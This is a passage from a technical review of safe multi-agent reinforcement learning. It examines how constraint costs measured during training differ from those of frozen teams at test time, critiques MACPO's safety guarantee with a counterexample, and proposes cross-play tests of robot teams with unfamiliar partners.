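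Removing the noise can greatly lower the cost. Suppose a robot's average speed is two standard deviations below the threshold, and all the variation comes from random actions. If the speeds are normally distributed, the robot exceeds the threshold on about 2.3% of steps, or 23 steps in an episode of 1,000. The training curve would show a cost just under a limit of 25. Without noise, the robot would never exceed the threshold, so its cost would be zero.

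The cost can also rise. For example, a team might take a short route with 40 unsafe steps 60% of the time and a long route with none the other 40%. Its expected cost is 24, which satisfies a limit of 25. A deterministic version that always makes the most likely choice takes the short route every time and has a cost of 40.

Continuous actions have a similar problem. A team pushing a package straight at an obstacle may rely on noise to nudge the package to one side, after which the agents steer around the obstacle. If the mean action at the start points straight ahead, the team may keep pushing towards the obstacle when the noise is removed. These examples are hypothetical, but they show why a policy that satisfies a limit with random actions may violate it with deterministic ones.

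In a team, the change also affects how the agents work together. Each leg of the Ant learned to act while the other legs made small random errors. When all four become deterministic, each leg's partners behave slightly differently than they did in training, even though no weights have changed. This may well help, since the partners become more predictable. But an evaluator should measure the effect before testing a new partner, or the results will mix the effect of removing the noise with the effect of the new partner.

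Another difference is how the program scales observations. Zheng and colleagues standardise each input using running averages that update during training, then load the saved averages and hold them fixed for evaluation. If an evaluator lets the averages keep updating, the policy's inputs still depend on recent episodes. Resetting the averages gives the policy inputs it never received in training.

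A frozen policy's results can therefore differ from its training curve even when the environment is unchanged. Both measurements used to calculate an execution-time gap should use the same checkpoint, the same kind of actions and the same saved scaling.

### Testing finished teams separately

Zheng and colleagues trained every method with six seeds and gave the resulting teams the same starting situations. They built three tasks outside the suites described above:

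- In transport, three agents push a square package around obstacles, and the package must stay at least 2 cm clear of them. Each trained team had 500 test episodes.
- In navigation, four agents pass through two barriers while keeping a communication network connected. Each team had 128 test episodes.
- In traffic control, six agents regulate how many vehicles enter a central region, which has a maximum occupancy. Each team had 1,000 test episodes.

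SafeDiSTL's cost measures the worst violation in an episode. At each step, the algorithm adds only the amount by which the current violation exceeds the worst one so far. If a package comes 1 cm too close to an obstacle, then 3 cm, then 2 cm, the step costs are 1, 2 and 0, and the total is 3. A long violation therefore has the same total cost as a short one of the same depth. During training, SafeDiSTL divides each increase among the agents according to how strongly their actions affected the safety margin.

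For testing, Zheng and colleagues mainly report rates. The constraint satisfaction rate is the share of episodes without any violation, so subtracting it from 100% gives a violation rate. The safe success rate is the share of episodes in which the team reaches the goal and has no violation. With one obstacle in the transport task, the results were:

| Method | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
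|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, which ignores cost | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

The last column shows how often teams reached the goal without a violation. MAPPO-Lagrangian's teams reached the goal in about a third of episodes and avoided violations in about a third, but did both in only 7%, so in many of the safe episodes the team failed at its task. The pattern is even clearer in the navigation task for a variant of SafeDiSTL that penalized all agents equally for every unsafe step. It avoided violations in 90.4% of episodes, the highest rate of any method there, but reached the goal in only 12.6%.

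How safe MACPO looked depended heavily on the task. In transport, its teams never reached the goal, and they kept the package clear of the obstacle about as rarely as teams that ignored cost. In navigation, they avoided violations in 31.3% of episodes. In traffic control, their time above the occupancy limit, as a fraction of MAPPO's, was zero to three decimal places.

Two things complicate the comparison. First, MACPO limits expected cost, whereas the satisfaction rate counts an episode as a failure after any violation. The transport and navigation results do not include mean cost, so it is unclear whether MACPO's teams broke the constraint they were trained to satisfy. Second, SafeDiSTL trains one network shared by all agents in these two tasks, whereas MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train one per agent. With the same number of simulation steps, each separate network learns from less experience,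 so the baselines may have needed longer training.

### What the figures cover

| Paper | Source of the cost figure | Training runs | Evaluation episodes | Actions | Statistic | Partner, observations or failures changed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Curves over training; type of episode not stated | 5 | 32 in the settings; use in the curves not stated | Not stated | Cost curve | No |
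| Shmueli and Shperberg | Episodes just before a checkpoint in training | 3, in a few cases 2 | None separate | Sampled, as in training | Mean cost and standard deviation across runs | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Frozen teams on separate episodes | 6 | 500, 128 or 1,000 per team | Deterministic in transport and navigation | Mainly satisfaction and safe success rates; time above the limit in traffic | No |

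The last column does not mean that conditions never varied. Zheng and colleagues tested transport with one, two and three obstacles, and SafeDiSTL's satisfaction rate fell from 82.0% to 55.4% and then 17.4%. Each agent's network takes 21 inputs with one obstacle, 23 with two and 25 with three. A network trained for one setting cannot accept observations from another, so the three rates must come from separately trained teams. They show that the task becomes harder to learn as obstacles are added, but they don't measure how a team trained with one obstacle would perform if it met a second.

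Starting situations vary considerably within each setting. The transport task uses one of eight layouts, rotates or reflects it, and shifts each obstacle slightly. The navigation task moves the barriers and openings, and the traffic control task varies the demand and the rate at which vehicles can leave the centre. This variation makes the tests more informative than repeating one fixed start, but it also appears to be part of training, so the tests still take place under training conditions.

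Shmueli and Shperberg came closer to testing a change between learning and acting. CA-MAMBA's agents normally exchange messages about their previous actions and internal states. In one experiment, the agents learned from imagined episodes with messages but acted without messages in every episode they collected. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 25, the mean cost was 64.4 without messages and 16.6 with them.

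That difference comes almost entirely from one run. The standard deviation without messages was 103.8, and since a cost cannot be negative, one of the three runs must have had a cost of about 184 and the other two about 9 combined. With a limit of 5, the mean cost was lower without messages (11.1 compared with 18.2). Shmueli and Shperberg find no consistent effect on cost.

The experiment also differs from a communication failure after training. The agents acted without messages throughout training, and the cost of those episodes set the weight on cost for later updates, so training could respond if the agents became less safe. A team whose policies were frozen before it lost its messages could not adjust.

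## What do the training guarantees cover once conditions change?

A proof could limit a trained team's constraint cost with a new partner or a failed motor even where nobody has measured it. Gu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for the algorithm behind MACPO and describe it as holding "at every iteration". But the guarantee covers only joint policies that the algorithm produces, in an environment that stays the same. One lemma behind it also appears to be wrong as printed in the case that matters for a changed partner. A valid bound for a changed partner takes a few lines to derive, but it is far too loose to replace a test.

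### What Theorem 4.4 promises

Gu and colleagues first describe an idealised algorithm, then present MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian as practical approximations to it. Their Theorem 4.4 concerns the idealised version. If π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on are the joint policies it produces in successive rounds, then for every round k and every agent i,

J_R(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J_R(πₖ) and J_Cⁱ(πₖ) ≤ cⁱ

J_R is the team's expected discounted reward, J_Cⁱ is agent i's expected discounted cost, and cⁱ is that agent's limit. Under the theorem, expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and every joint policy meets every limit in expectation. If its conditions held, the theorem would therefore cover both the team's cost while it learns and the finished team's cost in the same simulator.

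A training guarantee would limit only the average, like the constraint itself. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) instead defines safety as zero constraint violation and reports that many existing algorithms train unstably under that definition.

The proof relies on the advantage of each action, which is the extra reward or cost to expect from taking that action now instead of drawing one from the current policy. It also limits how far each agent's policy can move in a round. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. MACPO departs from the idealised algorithm on almost every point:

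| What the proof assumes | What MACPO does |
|---|---|
| The first joint policy meets every limit | Starts from a team that may be unsafe |
| Exact advantages for every state and action | Estimates advantages from sampled episodes, using learned critics |
| No policy moves too far in any state | Limits the average movement over sampled states |
| The cost check includes a margin for the movement of the agents' policies | Leaves out the margin |
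| Each update solves its optimisation problem exactly | Solves an approximate problem, then shrinks the step until it passes a check on sampled data |
| Policies depend on the full state | Each policy takes only its agent's own observation |
| Dynamics, starting states and cost functions stay the same | The same, as long as the team stays in its simulator |

The first condition, a safe initial policy, is easy to miss because a comment in the idealised algorithm's pseudocode allows unsafe ones. The theorem cannot hold from an unsafe start because its guarantee includes round 0. The proof also requires the current policy to be safe so that the permitted movement is not negative. Gu and colleagues started their experiments with unsafe teams, so their cost curves begin outside the theorem's conditions.

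The missing margin matters too. In the idealised algorithm, the margin is the KL divergence multiplied by

ν = 4γ max|A| / (1 − γ)²

where max|A| is the largest cost advantage in absolute value. With γ = 0.99, ν is 39,600 times that advantage. If the largest advantage is 1 and the team is 4 below its limit, the agents' KL divergences can add up to only about 0.0001 in a round. A team restricted to such small steps would probably learn very slowly. MACPO allows larger steps by giving up the margin that was supposed to make them safe.

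Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximations can produce a policy that breaks the constraint, which is why MACPO has a recovery step. Zheng and colleagues note that the bounds hold under MACPO's assumptions, and that practical updates do not guarantee that every trajectory satisfies the constraints. Zhao, Yang and colleagues make a weaker claim for the later algorithm in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2023), which they say has an approximate upper bound on its worst-case constraint violation.

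### Teams the algorithm did not produce

Even without any approximations, Theorem 4.4 applies only to the sequence of joint policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on. If an evaluator replaces one leg's policy with one from another training run, the new joint policy is not in that sequence. The theorem then doesn't limit its cost, even if the other run also satisfied the theorem.

Gu and colleagues mention two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Extending their example shows why agents from two safe training runs may be unsafe together. In the first run, car A learns to wait and car B learns to go. In the second run, B learns to wait and A learns to go. Neither team has a collision. If A from the second run is paired with B from the first, both cars go, and they collide every time they reach the junction together. The opposite pairing is safe, but neither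 car moves.

The theorem also does not cover less obvious changes. Turning off exploration noise after training gives a joint policy that the algorithm did not produce, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The guarantee also does not apply if the dynamics change, for example because a motor fails or the floor is slippery.

### Lemma 4.3 and a counterexample

Lemma 4.3 in the same paper looks more useful, because it applies to any two joint policies, whoever trained them. Let π be the old joint policy and π′ the new one. The lemma is

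J_Cⁱ(π′) ≤ J_Cⁱ(π) + Lⁱ(π′ⁱ) + νⁱ Σₕ D(πʰ, π′ʰ)

Here Lⁱ is the surrogate cost, which estimates how much agent i's cost changes by averaging the cost advantages of the agent's new actions over the states that the old team visits. D is the largest KL divergence between an agent's old and new policies in any state, and the sum covers all agents. The multiplier νⁱ, given above, is calculated from agent i's cost advantages.

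If only a partner changes, the frozen agent's policy stays the same, so its surrogate is zero and the lemma's bound reduces to the old cost plus νⁱ times the partner's KL divergence. An evaluator could then bound the execution-time gap without running the new team.

The difficulty comes from agent i's cost advantage. As printed in the 2021 preprint, it depends on the state and agent i's own action, and averages over the actions that the partners' old policies would choose, so it contains no information about what happens if a partner does something new.

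A two-agent example is enough to break the inequality. It does not come from the published literature, so each step is set out for readers to check:

1. Agent 2 controls a gate that starts closed. At each step it can leave the gate closed or open it, and an open gate stays open.
2. Agent 1 has a cost of 1 on every step that begins with the gate open, and 0 otherwise. Its own actions have no effect on anything.
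3. Under the old policies, agent 2 never opens the gate, so agent 1's expected cost is 0.
4. Whatever agent 1 does, its future cost is the same. Its cost advantage is therefore zero for every action in every state, which makes both its surrogate and ν¹ zero.
5. Agent 2 changes to a policy that opens the closed gate with probability 0.001 at each step. Its KL divergence is finite, about 0.001, and multiplying it by zero gives zero.

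According to the lemma, agent 1's new cost is at most 0. With γ = 0.99, its actual expected discounted cost is

1/(1 − 0.99) − 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 100 − 91 = 9

The example fits the constrained Markov game, in which an agent's cost depends on the state and its own action. It also does not require the advantage to be exactly zero. If agent 1's actions had a tiny effect, ν¹ would be tiny, and the bound would still fall far short of 9.

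The proof goes wrong when it treats the team as a single agent to use a result from trust region policy optimisation, a single-agent method. That result requires the advantage of the whole team's action, but the proof uses the advantage averaged over the partners' old actions, which omits the part that the partners control. With the team's advantage, opening the gate has an advantage of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and the surrogate becomes 100 × 0.001 × 99 = 9.9. This is above the true cost of about 9, as it should be.

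Gu and colleagues stress that an agent's surrogate cost does not depend on the other agents' new policies, because this lets each agent check only its own update. The corrected surrogate does depend on those policies, so an agent can no longer check its update separately.

The error also affects the theorem, whose proof uses the lemma. The idealised algorithm is meant to keep agent 1's cost within its limit by bounding how far agent 2's policy can move. The bound is agent 1's remaining cost allowance divided by ν¹, so when ν¹ is close to zero, agent 2's policy can change almost freely. Suppose the team earns more reward with the gate open, agent 2 has no cost of its own, and agent 2's first policy rarely opens the gate. Successive updates can then make agent 2 open the gate more often until agent 1's cost exceeds its limit. So even during training, the guarantee needs a corrected lemma or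 an extra condition that rules out such cases.

Giving every agent the same cost, as in the Ant task, helps only partly, because each leg's check includes the effect of its own update but not those of the others. Suppose the limit is 10, the team's current cost is 6, and each leg's update would raise the cost by 3. In the printed version of MACPO, each leg adds its own estimated increase to the team's cost before the round, so all four checks give 9 and pass. If the effects add up, the team's new cost is 18. The next round would begin above the limit, and the recovery step would try to reduce the cost. Omitting the other legs' updates could contribute to the overshoots that Shmueli and Shperberg measured, although their experiments do not isolate this effect and the program they ran may differ from the printed algorithm.

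No correction appears to have been published. The abstract of the later journal version, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, repeats the claim that the algorithm satisfies the constraints at every iteration. The abstract does not show whether the journal's lemma uses the same averaged advantage, so the counterexample applies only to the preprint's wording.

### A bound for a changed partner

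A valid bound needs a measure of how different the new partner is. A convenient one is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of actions. If the total variation is β, one action can be drawn from each policy so that the two actions differ with probability β.

Imagine two copies of the robot, one with the old partner and one with the new. They start in the same state, and the frozen agents and the physics use the same random draws in both. As long as the partners' actions have been identical, the two copies are in the same state and have the same cost. If the total variation is at most β in every state, the probability that the copies have separated before step t is at most 1 − (1 − β)ᵗ. After they separate, a 0/1 cost can differ by at most 1 per step. For an episode of T steps, the undiscounted gap therefore satisfies

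G ≤ Σₜ [1 − (1 − β)ᵗ] = T − [1 − (1 − β)ᵀ] / β, for t = 0 to T − 1

With T = 1,000 and β = 0.001, the bound is about 368 unsafe steps. The bound grows quickly with the difference between the partners:

| Total variation in every state, at most | Largest possible rise in expected cost over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 48 |
| 0.001 | 368 |
| 0.01 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 990 |

No smaller bound can hold for every environment, because the gate example reaches this one exactly. The new partner opens the gate with probability 0.001 at each step, and every step after it opens is unsafe.

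A difference of 0.001 is very small. If two partners draw a motor force from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, their total variation reaches 0.001 when their means differ by only 0.25% of that standard deviation. Partners from separate training runs are likely to differ by much more. If two deterministic policies choose even slightly different forces in every state, their total variation is 1 and the bound is 999 unsafe steps out of 1,000.

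Most robots can recover from a single error more easily than the gate can. If one leg pushes too hard once, the other legs can often correct the error within a few steps. Let M be the most that a single different action by the partner can add to the expected cost of the rest of the episode, if the old partner acts from then on. The gap is then at most TβM. With T = 1,000, β = 0.001 and M = 20, the limit falls from 368 to 20.

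This second bound is more informative, but M is unknown for the published teams and could be large, because a single bad push might topple the Ant and make every remaining step unsafe. An evaluator could estimate M in a simulator by replacing one action at a time, but finding the worst state and action would be hard. It would be easier to run the new team and measure its constraint violations directly.

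Zhu and colleagues derive a worst-case bound for perturbed observations, but violations still need to be measured. Under a bound of 368, a particular new partner could add 300 unsafe steps or none, and only tests with new partners can show which.

### Is a changed condition a fair test?

One could object that these tests are unfair to the algorithms. A constrained Markov game specifies its dynamics, starting states and cost limits, and the algorithm is meant to find a good joint policy for that game. A benchmark for constrained optimisation need only test whether it did so. Replacing a partner or disabling a motor creates a different game, which the algorithm was not trained to solve, so failing there is little evidence of poor optimisation.

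The way the field is usually divided supports this objection. Kushwaha and colleagues treat robust reinforcement learning, which handles uncertain models and adversarial disturbances, as a different problem formulation from safe reinforcement learning, which handles explicit constraints. The possible changes also have no natural limit. An evaluator who can choose them freely can make almost any method look unsafe, because any team will fail with a bad enough new partner.

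Researchers rarely limit their claims to the stated game. Kushwaha and colleagues include deployment in the goal of safe reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues motivate their benchmark suites partly with modular robots that can be "quickly paired and assembled for different tasks", which is close to a description of a partner change. For a robot with interchangeable modules, a trained policy's constraint cost with the original modules is not enough evidence that the robot will be safe.

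The objection is right that a high constraint cost with a new partner does not show that MACPO solved its optimisation problem badly. That cost should not lower the algorithm's score on the problem, but it does count against a claim that the trained team is ready for new partners. A benchmark can report costs with the original and new partners separately, so that a method designed only for the original game gets credit for solving it.

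The proposed use can also narrow down which changes to test. For a modular robot, a module from another training run is a reasonable partner, but a module that deliberately tries to crash the robot is relevant only if someone might tamper with it. The evaluator should also check that the limit is still achievable. If a robot with a dead motor cannot stay upright under any policy, its cost reflects the damage and is little evidence about the team's policies. One way to check is to train a second team under the changed condition. If that team stays within the limit, the limit was achievable, and the original team's excess cost comes from its policies.

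## What happens to cost when a partner changes?

Agents that trained together can do much worse with partners from another training run, even if both runs used the same algorithm. Most of the evidence concerns reward. A few studies of driving, racing and navigation count collisions or other unsafe events, and their results range from almost no change to a large rise in failed races. Nobody appears to have published results from changing partners in Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo or the other safe suites, although the test would take fewer simulation steps than a single training run.

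### Two safe rules and a collision

In the earlier example, two cars from separate, safe training runs collide at a junction. Suppose the pair in one run learned to yield to the car on the left, and the pair in the other learned to yield to the car on the right. Car A arrives from the south and car B from the east, so B is on A's right and A is on B's left.

If A yields to the left and B to the right, each car checks the empty side, and they collide. If they swap rules, both wait.

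The two rules are equally good, so which one a pair learns depends on chance. Once the pair settles on one, it never trains with cars that follow the other.

The example also shows why reward is a poor substitute for cost. If the cars earn reward only for crossing safely, both mixed pairs earn nothing, but one collides every time and the other never does. A large fall in reward after a partner change could therefore come with a large rise in cost or no rise at all.

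### Cross-play

The standard test of this kind is cross-play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* to test agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The highest possible score is 25. For each training method, they trained 12 agents, using three seeds for each of four network designs, then had every pair play 10,000 games.

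Agents trained with a method called SAD scored 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with partners from other runs. They had learned private codes, so one agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean that it should play the second.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels the card colours for each agent during training, which makes it harder for them to agree on codes that depend on a particular colour. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and adding a task in which agents predict whether a card is playable raised it to 22.07.

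Two agents were also tested with 20 people from a board game club. A good score with partners that differed only in their seed was not enough to predict a good score with people. The agent trained without Other-Play had scored 20.99 with such partners, but it averaged 9.15 with people, and its teams lost all their lives in 85% of games. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people, and its teams lost all their lives in 45% of games. Some of these losses must be due to ordinary human mistakes, but both agents played the same decks.

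Later work found that Other-Play helps less when more of the team is unfamiliar. In the three-player version of Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves and 17.36 in teams drawn from three separate runs. Teams with three different agents were harder than teams with two copies of one agent and one newcomer. The paper's own method, which discourages conventions, scored lower than Other-Play with copies of itself (20.52) but dropped much less in mixed teams (20.41).

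Varying the environment during training can also help. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports results from a small grid task where agents saw only nearby squares. Agents trained across many environments had a cross-play score of 0.74 on new environments, compared with 0.61 for agents trained with a population of partners and 0.03 for agents trained only with themselves.

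Cross-play carries over to cost with one substitution. For two teams π₁ and π₂ with two roles each, the cross-play cost is

XP_C(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J_C(π₁¹, π₂²) + J_C(π₂¹, π₁²) ]

where the upper number is the role and the lower number is the team. Subtracting the average cost of the two original teams gives an execution-time gap. At the junction, with a cost of 1 per collision, the cross-play cost is ½(1 + 0) = 0.5. Neither mixed pair has a cost of 0.5, so an evaluator should report both orders as well as their average.

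### Partners reserved for testing

Cross-play uses whatever partners the training runs produce. Another approach is to build a set of partners used only for testing.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested agents with strangers in 21 games, using about 85 test scenarios. The agents under test outnumber the strangers in some scenarios and are the minority in others. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this mixture of familiar and unfamiliar individuals. The original paper rescales each scenario's scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Several agents with high training scores did poorly in the tests. In a game where players gain by hunting together, agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own. With strangers, however,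 they scored closer to random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and could be exploited.

That result is weak evidence about a robot's legs, which have no separate interests. The design also needs a change before it suits the safe suites. Leibo and colleagues draw each player's policy independently to penalise teams with a fixed division of labour, but in a robot, the left hind leg's policy has to stay on the left hind leg. Their secondary measure is more useful here because it records outcomes for both the strangers and the agents under test. A safety version would count harm to the new partner.

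Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, train test partners by adding rewards for particular events, such as picking up a certain ingredient in a cooking game. They then choose a subset of partners that call for different responses. For each partner, they also train a "best response", an agent that learns to work with that partner, and they score the tested agent by dividing its return by the best response's return. In a football task, agents trained only with themselves scored 0.20, while six methods designed for unfamiliar partners scored between 0.66 and 0.81.

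Comparing an agent with the best response to the same partner helps distinguish poor coordination from a poor partner. If no agent could do well with a partner, a low return with it does not show that the agent under test coordinates poorly. For cost, an evaluator should subtract the best response's cost from the agent's instead of dividing by it, because the best response may have a cost of zero.

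*Ad hoc teamwork* is a related problem in which one agent joins unfamiliar teammates. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes teammates that can contribute to the task but that the newcomer cannot control or reprogram. Hu and colleagues note that this research usually lets the newcomer learn about its teammates as it goes, whereas their own test gives a fixed policy no time to adapt. The frozen legs of the Ant also have fixed policies and no time to adapt.

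### Constraints with new teammates

Algorithms for ad hoc teamwork have mostly ignored safety constraints. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) write in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* that the leading ones consider only returns. Their example is a warehouse where a company controls only one of the robots. Some of the other robots slow down to avoid crashes, while others move fast and recklessly.

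Their algorithm takes recorded episodes, a set of candidate policies for the robot and a list of possible teammate types. It uses part of the data to estimate how the warehouse behaves and which type each teammate belongs to. It uses the rest to estimate how each candidate would perform on each constraint and to calculate a cautious bound on that estimate. It discards any candidate whose bound fails a constraint, then returns the remaining one with the highest reward or reports that it found no solution. If the permitted chance of error is 5% and there are 20 candidates, the algorithm allows each candidate a 0.25% chance of error, so that testing many candidates doesn't raise the overall chance above 5%.

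The guarantee depends on teammates continuing to behave as they did in the data. If a reckless robot replaces a cautious one, the calculation no longer applies. The method therefore chooses a safe policy for known teammates, and an evaluator would still have to measure cost with a new teammate.

Tests of partner changes on the established safe suites are harder to find. Two arXiv searches in October 2026, one for safe ad hoc teamwork and one for safe multi-agent reinforcement learning with unseen partners from 2025 onwards, showed no such test among their top results. The searches did not cover the wider web, so one may exist. Zhang and colleagues used two HalfCheetah tasks from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, but their main results on those tasks come from teams that trained together.

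### Learned cars among other drivers

One result from driving, the closest real use of the junction example, counts against that example. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes cross-play between five independently trained seeds, with policies moved from Boston to Singapore and vice versa. Success rates were nearly the same with partners from other seeds as with partners from the same seed.

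Lanes and road layouts may explain this result, because they already determine many choices that would otherwise be arbitrary. The comparison also used checkpoints selected for good trade-offs between success and realistic driving, and weaker ones might rely more on habits specific to their own training. The comparison is still good evidence that separate training doesn't always produce incompatible drivers. It measures success and realism, so adding a separate collision rate would make it a stronger safety test.

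Replacing the partners with human drivers is a larger change. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares self-play, where the same policy drives every car, with human replay, where it drives one car and the others follow paths recorded from human drivers. The recorded cars cannot brake or swerve to avoid the learned car, so they sometimes hit it from behind. The paper therefore reports at-fault collisions separately from all collisions.

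When a robot is tested with a new partner, total cost may rise because the partner did something that no teammate could have corrected. The test needs to separate this cost from cost the robot could have prevented. If the partners are recordings of people, cost may also be higher than it would be with real people, who would have reacted to the robot.

Collision rates can differ considerably between seeds before any partner changes. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) reports a mean collision rate of 3.33% across ten seeds of a standard method on 50 driving scenarios, with individual seeds ranging from 1.9% to 4.5%. If an evaluator compared a mixed team with a different team's baseline, the choice of seed alone could produce a difference of two percentage points. Evaluators should compare each mixed team with the original team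 it came from.

### More agents than in training

A test can also keep the policy the same and add more copies of it or more rivals. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests policies with more racers than they trained with. The best method, league play, trains against a varied pool of opponents that includes earlier versions of the policy. About 90% of its racers finished in four-agent races, the size used in training, but only 56% finished in eight-agent races. Racers trained alone had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate in four-agent races, because they all chose the same line.

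Averaged over all numbers of racers, the crash rate was 23.30% with league play and 77.99% with training alone. This supports training with varied opponents, but the averages combine familiar and unfamiliar numbers of racers, so the difference isn't an execution-time gap. Teammates might also leave each other more room than rival racers do.

Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They trained one policy with eight agents that had to reach targets without colliding, then ran copies of it in teams of up to 512. Their safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for the whole episode. It barely changed with the size of the team, but the expected number of unsafe agents grew:

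| Agents | Safety rate | Expected unsafe agents per episode | Episodes with any unsafe agent, if agents fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 | 92% |

The last two columns are calculations from the published rates. The last column assumes that agents fail independently, but a collision between two agents makes both unsafe, so the true shares are probably lower. A team can have a very low unsafe rate per agent and still have an unsafe event in most episodes. Which measure matters depends on whether a collision affects only the robots involved or stops the whole operation.

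Zhang and colleagues kept the density of agents constant, so each agent had roughly as many neighbours as in training, and those neighbours ran the same policy. The racing test put more racers on the track. Its larger drop suggests that crowding matters more than the total number of agents, though the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. Neither test introduced a partner with a different policy.

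### Replacing one role at a time

The missing test on the safe suites is simple to set up. For the Ant with four legs, it could go as follows:

1. Train five teams that differ only in their seed. Choose a checkpoint for each without looking at any mixed team, then freeze its policies and the saved scaling of their observations.
2. Save 100 starting states, including the positions of any obstacles, and use them for every team. Check that the simulator really restores them.
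3. Run each original team once from every starting state, and save the reward and cost at every step.
4. Replace one leg's policy with the policy for the same leg from another team. The new policy brings its own observation scaling with it.
5. Run the mixed team from the same 100 states, with the same choice of sampled or deterministic actions.
6. Put the original policy back, and repeat for every leg and every other team.

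Each of the five teams has four roles, and each role can be filled by an agent from any of the other four teams, which gives 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 replacements. At 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, the replacements take 8 million steps, and the original teams add another 500,000. Shmueli and Shperberg's runs of MACPO took 10 million steps each, so five such runs would take 50 million. The whole test would add 17% to that, and its steps take less computation than training steps because no network is being updated.

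*Off-Belief Learning* suggests that one newcomer is an easier test than a team of strangers, so an evaluator with a larger budget could mix the teams more thoroughly:

| Mixed teams from five seeds | Number of teams | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles, every mixture | 20 | 2 million |
| Four roles, one replaced | 80 | 8 million |
| Four roles, each from a different seed | 120 | 12 million |
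| Four roles, every mixture | 620 | 62 million |

With two roles, there are 40 possible replacements but only 20 different mixed teams, because two replacements produce each team. For example, giving team 1 the second agent from team 2 produces the same team as giving team 2 the first agent from team 1. The evaluator can run each mixed team once and compare it with both original teams.

Besides the usual costs, rewards and limit, the results for every replacement should include the cost of the team that supplied the new policy. If that team was already far over the limit, its policy may be unsafe with any teammates. Averages by role can show whether replacing a hind leg raises cost more than replacing a front leg, but the individual results should stay available because a single dangerous pairing may not be noticeable in an average of 80 results.

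### When the partner is a leg

Changing partners is a realistic test for driving, since cars from different companies meet on the road every day. The Ant's four policies would normally be installed together, so replacing one is realistic only if the legs are interchangeable modules or an engineer retrains and updates a single leg. Otherwise, the test is better understood as a measure of how much the legs depend on each other's learned behavior.

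Legs may depend heavily on each other because walking requires a shared rhythm. One team may learn to move diagonal legs together while another learns to hop, so moving a leg from one team to the other could make the robot fall over. In the corridor task, the cost could then approach 1,000 even if the robot never goes near a wall. In a task with a speed limit, the same replacement might make the robot stumble along slowly and reduce the cost to zero. The same loss of coordination could therefore produce opposite gaps in cost, and checking the reward would help to reveal this.

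Tasks with separate bodies, or with parts that different suppliers might plausibly make, have clearer meanings:

- In TwoArmPegInHole, each arm can have its own agent, and a new arm that approaches at a different speed or angle directly affects the cost.
- In the tasks where one robotic hand throws an object to another, the catching hand may have learned to expect a particular throw. However, the cost concerns the position of a finger, so a dropped object would reduce the reward without necessarily adding any cost.
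- With Safety-Gymnasium's FreightFranka, a warehouse could well update the policy for the base and keep the one for the arm.
- MultiGoal, with its two separate robots, is the closest of these tasks to the junction. If collisions between the robots turn out to have no cost, an evaluator would first have to add one, or the robots could crash into each other and show a gap of zero.

### Which new partners to use

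Policies from other seeds are the easiest partners to obtain, because an evaluator who trains several teams already has them. They are also better evidence than one might expect. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) took a program that implements Other-Play and varied details such as the network design and learning schedule, to imitate what independent programmers might do. They kept the 11 versions that played well enough with their own partners and trained eight seeds of each. In the cooperative game Yokai, partners from the same version averaged 4.89, and partners from different versions averaged 4.85.

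This supports using seeds as a substitute for other versions of the same algorithm, at least for one game and for a method designed to work with unfamiliar partners. It is weaker evidence about MACPO, which was not designed for this. Partners from a different algorithm may also be a harder test. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) uses a task with control divided between partners, and pairs agents with unfamiliar partners from four training procedures, including the agent's own. The performance of agents from two common procedures still depended on how their partners had been trained, while that of agents trained with delayed and inconsistent partners did not. All of these comparisons use return, as does the all-pairs test in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026).

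Wang and colleagues give another reason to vary partners by more than their seeds. In two cooking layouts, they ranked five methods by how well their agents worked with people, then compared that ranking with those from artificial partners. Rankings from partners trained only with themselves had correlations of 0.70 and 0.10 with the human rankings, compared with 0.90 and 1.00 for ZSC-Eval's partners. With only five methods, moving one or two of them in a ranking changes the correlation a lot, but 0.10 is close to no agreement.

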